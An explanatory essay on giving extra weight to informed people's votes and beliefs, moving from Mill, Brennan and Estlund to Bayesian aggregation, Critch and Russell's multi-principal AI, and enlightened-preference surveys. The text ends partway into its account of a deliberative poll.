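In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner (2024) asks why Mill gave ignorant people a vote at all, if votes should go to those who use them well. He suggests that Mill saw two purposes in voting. Voters inform the government of their interests and point of view, which requires no expertise, and they contribute a judgement about the common good, which does. On this reading, everyone is owed a vote for the first reason, and competent people should have more votes for the second.

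This makes good sense of Mill's position, but extra votes raise a problem because a ballot doesn't separate the voter's judgement from the voter's interests. If the foreman gets a second vote because he has better judgement, he can also use it to protect foremen. Mill thought people should vote for what is right and not for their own interests, but he worried enough about class interests to limit extra votes.

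Many interpreters think Mill meant plural voting as a temporary step toward equal votes. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this reading. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill called equal voting "in principle wrong". Turner notes that Mill later conceded in his *Autobiography* that extra votes might not be necessary if everyone had an adequate education.

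Mill's test of competent judges goes further in one way, since people who know only one of two pleasures get no say in comparing them. But they lose nothing by this, because the judges decide only which pleasure is better, and their verdict doesn't make anyone's enjoyment count for less. Unequal weight is easier to defend for people's testimony about what is good than for their votes about who gets it.

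### Brennan's competent electorate

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan defends taking votes away from people who don't know enough, rather than giving knowledgeable people more votes, as Mill would. In the formula, this means g is 0 below some level of knowledge and 1 above it. Brennan uses the term "epistocracy" for a system that makes knowledge a legal requirement for power.

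Brennan's main argument compares voters to three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway, the second convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. He concludes that when people make important decisions and impose them on others by force, they must be competent and decide competently. Elections are important, and governments enforce the results, so he thinks voters should meet the same standard. He suggests something like a driving test, with questions about basic social science and the candidates.

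The comparison between voters and jurors is strongest when it concerns their power over other people. Brennan is right that a vote isn't just a way of running your own life, since the six who want well A would make the other four drink from it too. But a juror who has to leave a trial isn't harmed by the verdict, whereas a villager who loses her vote still has to drink the water. She also has much less protection against people who know a lot about wells but don't care about her. Mill thought that everyone had a right to feel insulted at having no vote at all.

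Brennan admits that politicians might rig the test to exclude their opponents. If they ran it badly enough, the results could be worse than if everyone voted. He suggests trying it first in one American state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire, and argues that even an imperfect test would be no more unjust than voting-age laws, which also exclude some competent people. But nearly all children eventually get the vote without doing anything, while adults who failed the test might keep failing it.

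### Estlund's objections

David Estlund, a democratic theorist, agrees with Brennan that some people know more about politics than others, and that giving the right experts more power could lead to better decisions. But he denies that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what you should eat, but can't force you to eat it. If being correct were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everybody else as long as Catholicism were true.

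Mill could reply that diet is a private matter. When ten people have to share a well, some will get their way over the others, so the four who have read the report can just as easily ask what makes the six boss. Estlund answers that political power needs a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept, even if many of them are mistaken about politics. He suspects that no division of people into those who know and those who don't would pass this test, and equal voting doesn't require such a division.

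Brennan replies that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being bosses, not to make experts the bosses. Lacking knowledge can disqualify you from power, he argues, even if having it doesn't entitle you to power. This is a good answer for his own proposal, but it doesn't help Mill, who wanted to give some people more power because they knew more. Brennan's proposal also still requires someone to decide who is incompetent. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people would disagree about this and that his system would therefore be unjust, but he thinks letting incompetent people vote is worse.

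*Authority and Expertise* gives another reason for caution that doesn't depend on what reasonable people would accept. An expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for some weakness in the people who obey and doesn't leave them with a very similar problem. Suppose the six residents can't judge whether a well is safe. If they also can't judge which of their neighbours understands wells, deferring to an expert means guessing who the expert is instead of guessing whether the well is safe.

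### Who tends to have the knowledge?

Estlund's other objection is that people with more education might share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. Caplan, the economist he was answering, had found that people with more education held different views on economics, after controlling for race, gender and class. Estlund pointed out that we now know to check for those traits, but there may be others nobody has thought of yet. He didn't claim that they do share such a bias, only that a reasonable person could worry about it, and that this was enough to undermine educated people's claim to authority.

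In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalize this into an argument about selection bias. Whatever leads some people to become informed may also make them worse at choosing. For example, following politics takes a lot of time and has little effect on your own life, so the people who do it may mostly be strong partisans.

Suppose studying an issue raises someone's chance of voting correctly by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%, but being a partisan lowers it by 30. An informed partisan then votes correctly 40% of the time, less often than an uninformed nonpartisan. If most informed voters are partisans, giving them extra votes will make the results worse. Yet knowledge still helps each voter, since an uninformed partisan would be right only 20% of the time. So informing people can be a good idea even when giving more weight to those who are already informed is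 not.

A defender of unequal votes can reply that uninformed people have biases too, and that nobody has shown theirs are smaller. That is true, but we still don't know which group would choose better. We would need some evidence that the informed group would before giving it extra power on that basis.

In US surveys, white, rich, employed and male citizens score higher on average on tests of political knowledge than black, poor, unemployed and female citizens. Extra votes for knowledge would give these advantaged groups still more power, even if informed voters have no hidden biases. In response, Brennan points out in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that advantaged people also vote more often, so real democracies already give them more influence. In the paper behind that essay, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he also argues that fairness alone doesn't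 require equal votes.

He then ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged people. Democracy comes third with compulsory voting and fourth with voluntary voting. Plural voting, Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, comes seventh, above only restricted suffrage. So even a leading critic of democracy thinks plural voting does worse than ordinary elections on this measure.

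Enlightened preference voting is at the top of his list. Everyone votes, and the government then calculates what the public would want if it were fully informed, correcting for the influence of race, income and similar traits. In the village, this would mean correcting the u's and leaving the w's equal. This avoids many of the objections to unequal votes, but someone still has to decide what counts as informed and get the statistics right.

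### When the people most harmed know the most

Unequal weights don't always favour people who are already powerful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss AI developers who train a system on people's ratings of how harmful its answers are. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope or a sexually demeaning image as harmful, giving all ratings equal weight will produce a system that causes harm. They suggest this may be a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by not taking what they know seriously. Developers could instead choose raters from the groups the harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects.

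Suppose ten people rate an image. Three belong to the group it insults and recognise the insult, while the other seven see nothing wrong. With equal weights, the image passes by 7 to 3. If each of the three gets a weight of 3, the image fails by 9 to 7. If we gave extra weight for general education instead, some of the seven might receive it, so who gains power depends on which knowledge we choose to count.

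The three have both more knowledge and more at stake, so it is hard to tell here which of these the extra weight is for. If it is for what they have at stake, we don't need to appeal to knowledge. The difference matters when someone has only one of the two. A researcher who has studied insults for years but isn't a target of them may know as much as the three, and a member of the group who has never come across this insult may know less than the researcher.

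People may also know more about one part of a harm than about another. Someone who has fallen ill after drinking from well A knows much better than her neighbours what the illness is like. But she may not know whether the water caused it, and the village needs someone who can test the water to find out. Giving her extra weight on how bad the illness is seems reasonable, but giving her extra weight on which well caused it needs a separate argument.

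### When would extra weight respect equal consideration?

Extra weight for informed preferences respects equal consideration only if it serves the people who don't receive it as well as those who do. A few conditions would make this more likely, though people disagree about how to interpret them.

One condition is that the knowledge should bear on the decision, as reading the report on well A does and a degree in Latin does not. Hardly anyone would dispute this in principle, but people with different values can disagree about what is relevant. Brennan considers an election between a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties and one who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter who cares mainly about civil liberties could reasonably say that she doesn't need to know much economics to choose. Giving extra weight to people who pass an economics test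 may just favour those who care more about the economy.

The knowledge should also be open to everyone. Mill's examinations and Brennan's voting test are both meant to let anyone qualify, but a test open to everyone can still be much harder for someone who works long hours or went to a bad school. Brennan compares his test to requiring surgeons to have medical degrees. If poor children have less chance of becoming surgeons, he argues, the injustice is in how society treats them and not in the requirement. The argument seems less convincing for votes. A patient from a poor family still benefits from having a skilled surgeon, but a poor voter who loses influence may get a government that gives less attention to bad schools. And if the knowledge is easy to get, as with a short report on a well, it would be simpler to give it to everyone and leave their votes equal.

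The most demanding condition is that the people with less weight would accept the arrangement if they had the knowledge themselves. The six residents who want well A would presumably be glad, after reading the report, that the others had outvoted them. But in a vote on the field by the river, the residents who have studied ecology might want a nature reserve, while the others want a temple and would still want it after studying ecology for years. The temple supporters' votes don't depend on a mistake, so they have no reason to accept less weight. Giving extra weight to those who have studied ecology would only favor people who prefer nature reserves.

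Estlund would probably not accept this condition as sufficient, because he asks what reasonable people could accept with the views they have now. Mill is somewhere in between. He wanted people with fewer votes to be able to understand the grounds for extra votes and see them as just, and he was very confident that they would. Arbital gives a reason to doubt such agreement in the case of CEV. If Alice asks Carol to support an AI that follows Alice's extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, Carol has no reason to agree unless she expects Alice's wishes to be closer to her own. Since nobody knows the results of extrapolation yet, extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious arrangement for them to agree on.

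The condition is also hard to apply without making extra weight unnecessary. To find out whether the six would accept being outvoted, an official has to work out what they would think after reading the report. But an official who can do that can also work out which well they would choose, and could count those choices equally.

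## Should extra weight attach to people or only to their beliefs?

An official who can't work out what the six would choose could still double the votes of the four who have read the report. This picks the right well when A is contaminated. But suppose the report finds both wells clean. The four who have read it want B because it is near their homes. The other six live near A and would still want A after reading the report.

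| Method | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Count stated wishes | 6 | 4 |
| Double the weight of the informed | 6 | 8 |
| Correct everyone's beliefs | 6 | 4 |

Nobody's preference here depends on a mistaken belief, so correcting everyone's beliefs changes nothing and A wins 6 to 4. Doubling the weight of the four people who read the report still gives B an 8 to 6 win. They get the well near their homes because they read a report that has nothing to do with distance.

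Doubling goes wrong because it multiplies a whole preference, which has two parts. One is what the resident believes about the water. The other is their tastes, the economists' word for what someone wants from each possible outcome, however trivial or serious. For one resident and well A, expected utility combines the two like this:

u(A) = P(clean) × U(A if clean) + P(contaminated) × U(A if contaminated)

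The P's represent the resident's beliefs, and the U's represent their tastes. Reading the report improves the P's. Doubling the resident's weight gives both their beliefs and their tastes twice the influence, so their wish for a short walk also counts twice.

### When better judges should get more weight

Extra weight for people works well when everyone wants the same thing and they disagree only about a fact. Each vote is then a judgement about the fact, and some people judge better than others. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for such a vote in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the two assumptions behind their rule. Voters make their errors independently of one another, and the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If a voter is right with probability p, the group has the best chance of being right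 when that voter's weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p))

A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to call a well contaminated when it is contaminated as when it is clean, so her vote for contamination multiplies the odds of contamination by 9. The same vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The two voters' weights are therefore the natural logarithms of 9 and 1.5, which are 2.20 and 0.41.

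If five of the 60% voters disagree with the expert, they multiply the odds against her by 1.5 five times, or about 7.6. That is less than her odds of 9, so the group should side with her. With six such voters the figure is about 11.4, so the group should side with them. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the group does better by counting their vote for the other side.

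This gives Mill's case for plural votes a precise form, but it also depends heavily on independence. The four informed residents have all read the same report, and if it is wrong they will all be wrong together. Treated as four independent experts, they have a total weight of 8.8, against 2.4 for their six neighbours. If they are only repeating the report, they should share a single weight of 2.20, and six independent neighbours would narrowly outweigh them. (If the six are all repeating one rumour, they should share a single weight of 0.41.)

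So the right weight for a person can depend on who else is voting. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study a condition that would prevent this: if two separate panels of experts both prefer x to y, the merged panel must prefer x too. They prove that, with some technical assumptions, each expert then has a fixed weight whatever the group, though a group may ignore its lower-ranked members. The condition fails when people share a source. Suppose two panels each have one reader of the same report and four independent 60% voters who disagree with it. Each panel should side with its reader, by 2.20 to 1.62 in log-odds. The merged panel should side with the eight voters, because their total is now 3.24 and the two readers still have only one report between them.

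The assumption of even odds is easier to relax. If nine wells in ten are clean, the village can add 2.20 to the "clean" side before counting any votes.

Somebody also has to know each voter's p. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate experts' competence from how often they expect to agree with them. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time. She and the 90% expert agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. She agrees with a 60% voter 52% of the time. If she uses these figures as their competence, their weights are 0.32 and 0.08, and the expert outweighs only four 60% voters. A judge who is right only 40% of the time would agree with the expert 42% of the time and give the expert a negative weight.

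A track record is better evidence than agreement, but a short one can mislead badly. The formula gives infinite weight to someone who has answered only one question and got it right, because their record is perfect. Even with longer records, small errors matter when estimated accuracy is close to 100%. Raising an estimate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the weight, which is more than the 90% expert's total weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) therefore also considers bounded weights, which limit the effect of measurement errors.

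When records are short, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the more cautious weight of p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the share of past questions the person got right. An expert who was right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.4, and a voter who was right 60% of the time gets 0.1, so the expert can only tie with four such voters. This protects the group from someone who got lucky once, but it makes less use of an outstanding expert.

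### Why there is no such weight for tastes

All of these weights depend on p, the chance of being right. A resident who wants the nearer well because she dislikes carrying water isn't right or wrong about anything, so she has no p. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that people readily accept trade between those with different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, but should be warier of trade between those with incompatible beliefs because at least one of them must be mistaken.

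People can be mistaken about what they would enjoy, like the monk who has no conception of gardening. But the monk's mistake is a belief about his own future, and we can use his p on that question to judge how far to trust that belief. His p is no reason to count his enjoyment for less than somebody else's.

Someone who thinks some ultimate aims are objectively better than others could still insist that people have a p for their aims, but they would need a way to measure it. We can estimate a well expert's p because someone eventually tests the water. In a dispute between a temple and a nature reserve, there is no similar test that both sides would accept.

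### When people agree for opposite reasons

Weighting whole preferences can also mislead when everyone agrees. Ana and Ben agreed on the pit behind the school only because they had opposite beliefs about whether it would fill with water. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", meaning that people have the same preference for different reasons.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing. If a man's chance of winning is p, the duel has an expected utility for him of p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5. This is above zero only if p is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure he will win, so both want to fight.

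The two men can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. Whoever wins, the total utility is 1 − 5 = −4, so an official who cares equally about both men should prefer that they not duel, whatever she believes about their shooting. Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that she can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that she should forbid it.

The beliefs in such cases needn't be foolish. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some are tired of their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. Both groups have thought about it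 carefully, but their reasons for wanting it conflict.

People can agree on a voting rule in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. Everyone therefore supports a two-thirds rule, expecting to win under it, even though one side must lose.

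### Mongin's impossibility result

Suppose an official wants to act for a group as a single rational person would, with one set of beliefs and one utility function. She also wants to follow the Pareto principle, preferring x to y whenever everyone in the group does. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that without this assumption, the official's two aims can be incompatible.

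If people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, she can meet both conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs or one member's utilities. Under a stronger version of the principle, she must also prefer x to y when some members do and the rest are indifferent, and then no combination works.

The duel helps explain why. Suppose the official gives one man a share w of the total weight and the other man the rest. If the man with share w wins, her utility is w − 5(1 − w), or 6w − 5. If he loses, it is 1 − 6w. For any w between 1/6 and 5/6, neither number is above zero, so she will oppose the duel whatever she believes. To agree with both men that they should fight, she has to give one of them more than five sixths of the weight and be very confident that he will win. The two men may agree on many other bets for equally bad reasons, and each of these restricts her further. Mongin shows that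 such cases are plentiful. In his framework, two people who rank some pair of outcomes oppositely will agree on some bet for opposite reasons if their beliefs differ at all.

The official therefore has to either stop following the group when its agreement is spurious or stop trying to choose as one person with one set of beliefs. According to Mongin, most writers would keep her choices consistent and drop the Pareto principle, though some would only restrict it. Either change has consequences well beyond duels. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that economists often use the principle to judge institutions such as financial markets, where people may trade because each expects to gain at the other's expense.

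### Combining beliefs and tastes separately

Gilboa and his co-authors restrict the principle. The official has to follow the group only when everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, as when the village tosses a fair coin to choose a well. (They state the condition for cases where everyone is indifferent between two such options, in which case she must be too.) They prove that she meets this condition exactly when she forms her beliefs and her utilities in two separate sums:

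P(s) = v₁P₁(s) + v₂P₂(s) + … + vₙPₙ(s), where the v's add up to 1

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here P₁(s) is the probability that person 1 gives to some state of the world s, such as A being contaminated, and v₁ is how much the official trusts person 1's beliefs. As before, w₁ is how much person 1's utility counts. Under the theorem, the official can choose both sets of weights, so she can give informed people larger v's and everybody the same w.

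In the village, suppose that each resident gives 10 to a clean well near home, 8 to a clean well further away and 0 to a contaminated one. Six residents live near well A and four near well B. Everyone knows that B is clean, but only the four near B have read the report on A, which they trust completely. The other six assume that A is clean. The official can double the readers' weight, or she can take her beliefs about the water only from the readers and count everyone's tastes equally.

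| Finding on A | Method | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | Double the readers' weight | 60 | 128 |
| Contaminated | Trust only the readers' beliefs | 0 | 88 |
| Clean | Double the readers' weight | 124 | 128 |
| Clean | Trust only the readers' beliefs | 92 | 88 |

If A is contaminated, both methods lead to B. If A is clean, doubling still leads to B because the readers live near it, while separating beliefs from tastes leads to A, which suits more people. Separating them also keeps the main practical advantage of doubling, which is that the official doesn't need to read the report herself.

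She may not even need exact v's. If she thinks A is contaminated with probability p, A's total is 92(1 − p), so B wins once p is above about 4%. If one resident puts the risk at 90% and another at 10%, any mixture of their beliefs favours B, so she needn't decide whom to trust more. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops a more general theory along these lines, in which people's beliefs may be imprecise. The group adds up tastes in the usual way but keeps a range of beliefs, built from combinations of its members' beliefs.

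Averaging beliefs is the best answer so far to how to use people's knowledge without favouring their interests, but it changes only what people believe about their options. If years of studying ecology would change what the six want for its own sake, the official can't use averaging to estimate how they would then feel about a nature reserve. The official would also need a theory of how such wants change.

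Averaging can also lose information. Mongin imagines an urn with a few white balls among many black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so each puts the chance of an even total at 10%. Any average of the two is also 10%. But the observer can work out from their answers that both drew white, so the total is two and certainly even.

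The two people agree about the probability, so the restricted condition would require the official to follow them, and she would be wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection, that an official who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their private information. The two people could also tell each other what they drew. As with reading the report aloud in the village, sharing the evidence works better than finding the right weights for people who haven't shared it.

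With simple averages, the verdict can also depend on whether the official averages beliefs before or after they are updated on new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, changes the duel so that one man is cautious and the other is reckless and doesn't mind dying. If the official averages their utilities, she should approve the duel only if the cautious man's chance of winning is above 80%. Both men then learn that the reckless one doesn't have a better weapon. If the official averages their beliefs and then updates on this news, she puts the cautious man's chance at 83% and approves. If each man updates first and she then averages their beliefs, she gets 72% and refuses.

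The difference arises because the cautious man had given a 90% probability to what they learned, and the reckless man only 30%. An official who remembers this should now give the cautious man's beliefs three times as much weight as the reckless man's. The result is 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 83%, the same as averaging first. An official who takes a fresh average ignores how well each man had predicted the news.

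Dietrich's solution is to keep adding utilities but combine beliefs by multiplying. For two equally trusted people, the official multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. She then gets just over 80% whichever order she uses. But if anyone with any weight gives something a probability of zero, the group has to as well, so a single resident who is certain that A is clean can stop the village from taking the risk seriously.

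### Weights that shift with predictive success

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the Pareto principle and let people's weights change instead. They consider an AI that acts for several parties with different beliefs. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would give one party more expected utility without giving another less, with each party's expected utility calculated from its own beliefs.

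In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If the robot bets on the colour, giving the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out.

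The reason is that the robot chooses its plan before it sees the cake. It maximises w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, each by their own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over everything the robot might see, of the probability she gives to seeing it multiplied by what she would then expect to get. The same is true for Bob. The robot can choose a different action for each observation, so once it has made an observation o it should maximise

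w₁P₁(o) × (Alice's expected utility after o) + w₂P₂(o) × (Bob's expected utility after o)

So it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. With these weights, giving her the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

The changes build up over time. Suppose the robot makes two observations, and Alice gave each a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave each 0.3. The weights go from 1:1 to 0.81:0.09, or 9:1. After ten such observations, they would be about 59,000:1. If the parties share the same beliefs, they give the same probability to everything that happens, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula again. Desai, Critch and Russell published a further version of this work in 2018 as *Negotiable Reinforcement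 Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

### A fair bet or a penalty on ignorance?

There is a good case that this is fair. Alice and Bob choose the plan knowing what the other believes, and each thinks it is a better deal than splitting the cake. The rule treats them alike, because it would favour Bob just as strongly if the cake turned out green. Critch also wanted such plans for a practical reason. Two countries may race to build their own powerful AIs if neither finds a shared one attractive enough, but they could agree to share one if each expects to do well under the plan.

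But the cake bet has the same structure as the duel. Total utility is 30 when the robot gives one person the whole cake, but would be 40 if it split the cake. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* requires that everyone prefer the change and that some single set of beliefs would make it attractive to each of them. Alice gains from the bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the test.

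The rule also rewards people for good predictions by giving them more of what they want, which has little to do with prediction. When the cautious duellist predicted the news better, it made sense to trust his beliefs three times as much. The formula that combines beliefs and tastes separately would do this by changing the v's. Critch and Russell's rule changes the w's instead, so the better predictor gets more cake and keeps the advantage in whatever else the AI decides for the two of them.

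This matters more in the village. Suppose an AI that starts with equal weights runs everything there and tests well A twice. The four who have read the report gave each result a probability of 0.9, and the other six gave each 0.3. Each of the four now has nine times the weight of each of the six, so the totals are 36 to 6. If the village then has to choose between a temple and a nature reserve, and everyone feels equally strongly, the four will get their way even if all six disagree. This is the second version of the two wells on a larger scale.

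Critch and Russell's assumptions rule out part of this worry. Their theorem applies to parties who know one another's beliefs, have already adjusted their own in response, and still disagree. The six residents who haven't seen the report aren't in that position, since they would change their minds if someone read it to them. Critch and Russell leave for future work how an AI should help people share information, perhaps in return for changes to their weights. An AI that applied the rule without first helping people share information would penalise the six because no one had told them what the report says.

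Some disagreements may last even after everyone has shared what they know. A person who makes an informed bet, and can afford to lose it, has little ground for complaint. The rule is much harder to defend for people who never agreed to it and can't leave, which would be the position of most people under an AI that acted for all of humanity. Critch and Russell themselves note that such contracts work only if the parties stay willing to honour them after the bets have been settled, and someone whose weight has fallen to one part in 59,000 has very little reason to do so.

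CEV would largely avoid the problem if extrapolation gave everyone the same beliefs, because the weights would then never change. If extrapolated people knew the same facts but drew different conclusions from them, the AI would still have to decide how to respond. Adjusting its trust in their beliefs seems better than adjusting how much their wishes count.

### When the correction itself is uncertain

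So far, the official has known what the residents would want after reading the report. Now suppose she has to guess in the village where both wells are clean. The four residents who have read the report want B. She thinks each of the other six has a 70% chance of still wanting A after reading it and a 30% chance of switching to B.

She can count each of the six as 0.7 of a vote for A and 0.3 of a vote for B, for totals of 4.2 for A and 5.8 for B. Alternatively, she can count each of them as a vote for A with a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A then loses by 4 to 2.4, the same margin of 1.6. The 0.4 measures her confidence in her guess about the six, not how much uninformed people count, because each of them still has one full vote, divided between two possibilities.

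In general, if the official's best guess about someone has a probability r of being correct, the weight is 2r − 1, which is twice r − ½ and so has the same form as Berend and Kontorovich's cautious weight. The log-odds rule would be a mistake here because it would give infinite weight to the four, whose informed wishes she already knows for certain, and the six could never win. That rule is for finding a single answer that is right for everybody, whereas she is trying to satisfy as many residents as she can, each with their own answer.

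The six still lose some influence because the official is uncertain about them, as people do with spread in CEV. If all six would want A once informed, correct predictions would have given A a 6 to 4 win. With her uncertainty, A wins only if she gives each of the six a probability above 5/6 of wanting it, and she should think hard before going below that. All six already say they want A, and a report that finds both wells clean gives them no obvious reason to change their minds. When the missing facts don't bear on what someone wants, their stated wish is very good evidence of their informed one. She could also read the report to two or three of the six and ask whether they still want A.

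The official may sometimes doubt the experts and not the residents. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a decision-maker consults experts who all put the same value on an option but reach it from quite different beliefs. She therefore doubts how much any of them know, and chooses a safe alternative that none of them would have picked. No choice of v's in a simple average would produce that result, because the average of identical values is that same value. If the well experts agreed on A but gave incompatible accounts of where its water comes from, the official might reasonably send everyone to a distant spring until somebody had tested the well again.

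## How much do preferences change when people learn more?

An official who reads the report to two or three residents and asks whether they still want well A is running a small experiment. Political scientists have run much larger ones, and have also used ordinary surveys to estimate what people would want if they knew more. They haven't observed a fully informed person, since nobody knows every relevant fact about immigration or taxes, but they can measure how far and in which direction people's views move when they know somewhat more, and whether people who disagreed end up closer together.

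### Simulating an informed public

The cheapest method doesn't inform anybody. As *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* describes it, researchers start with a survey that tests people's political knowledge, with questions such as how many senators each state has. The survey also asks for their views on policy and records their income, sex, race, party and so on. The researchers then simulate an informed public in three steps:

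1. They fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge and background.
2. They give everyone the top knowledge score and leave their backgrounds as they are.
3. They use the model to predict everyone's opinion again and average the results.

The model in step 1 can let the effect of knowledge vary from person to person. The political scientist Larry Bartels thought this was essential. He argued that better information about the candidates could make some voters more Republican and others more Democratic, depending on their circumstances.

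Suppose a town is deciding whether to charge for water by the bucket. Half of its people are farmers and half are shopkeepers, and a quiz scores their knowledge of the plan from 0 to 4. In the fitted model, farmers' support is 60% at a score of 0 and falls by 10 percentage points with each point scored. Shopkeepers' support is 40% at a score of 0 and rises by 5 percentage points with each point scored.

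| | Average knowledge | Support now | Support with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Shopkeepers | 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Everyone | 2 | 52.5% | 40% |

A narrow majority for the plan becomes a clear minority. But suppose the farmers had averaged 3 on the quiz and the shopkeepers 2. Then 30% of farmers and 50% of shopkeepers would support the plan, or 40% overall. Giving everyone the top score would lower support among farmers by 10 points and raise it among shopkeepers by 10, so overall support would stay at 40%. How much the public's view changes therefore depends both on who lacks the knowledge and on how the knowledge changes each person's view.

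Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) applied this kind of model to surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He was testing two hopeful ideas about ignorant voters. One was that they use shortcuts, such as party labels, to vote as they would if they were informed. The other was that their mistakes cancel out in a large electorate.

Neither idea held up. On average, a voter's chance of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what the model predicted for a fully informed voter. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later described voters' actual choices as about halfway between fully informed voting and flipping coins.

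Political scientists who added turnout to his model got a less dramatic result. In their simulations, more knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and firmer in their existing leanings. Few votes changed, and those changes largely cancelled out.

In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus extended the method from candidates to policies, comparing the public's surveyed and simulated opinions on questions such as the size of government and the deficit. He found that knowledge affects what people say they want, and that its uneven spread across society can distort the overall picture of public opinion, as it does with the farmers and shopkeepers. The public can look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally informed.

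The main weakness of these simulations is that they don't use data on people actually learning. They assume that a poorly informed farmer who learned more would come to think like today's well-informed farmers. But the well-informed farmers may differ in some other way, like the informed partisans in Ingham and Wiens's argument. If so, the estimated effect of knowledge will include the effect of partisanship, unless the survey measured partisanship too. Controlling for race and income doesn't solve this because, as Estlund points out, other traits may matter too.

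The measures of knowledge are also crude. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how informed each person seemed, on a five-point scale, and an interviewer may easily mistake a confident speaker for an informed one. A quiz is more objective, but someone who can name every Supreme Court justice may know nothing about water charges. "Fully informed" here means about as informed as the best-informed people in the survey, who may still have many false beliefs.

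We can partly check the simulations by informing people and measuring how their opinions change. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) compared simulated opinions with the results of a deliberative poll, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it, using the same respondents for both. Both methods showed broadly the same thing: knowledge strongly affects individual opinions, and much of this effect cancels out across the public, but the public's overall view would still shift substantially on a significant minority of issues. Because a deliberative poll follows the same people as they learn, this agreement makes it less likely that the simulations merely pick up hidden differences between informed and uninformed people.

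### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, the best-known recent deliberative poll. In September 2019, 526 registered US voters spent a long weekend in Dallas. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them as a representative sample. They received briefing materials with the best arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the materials for balance.

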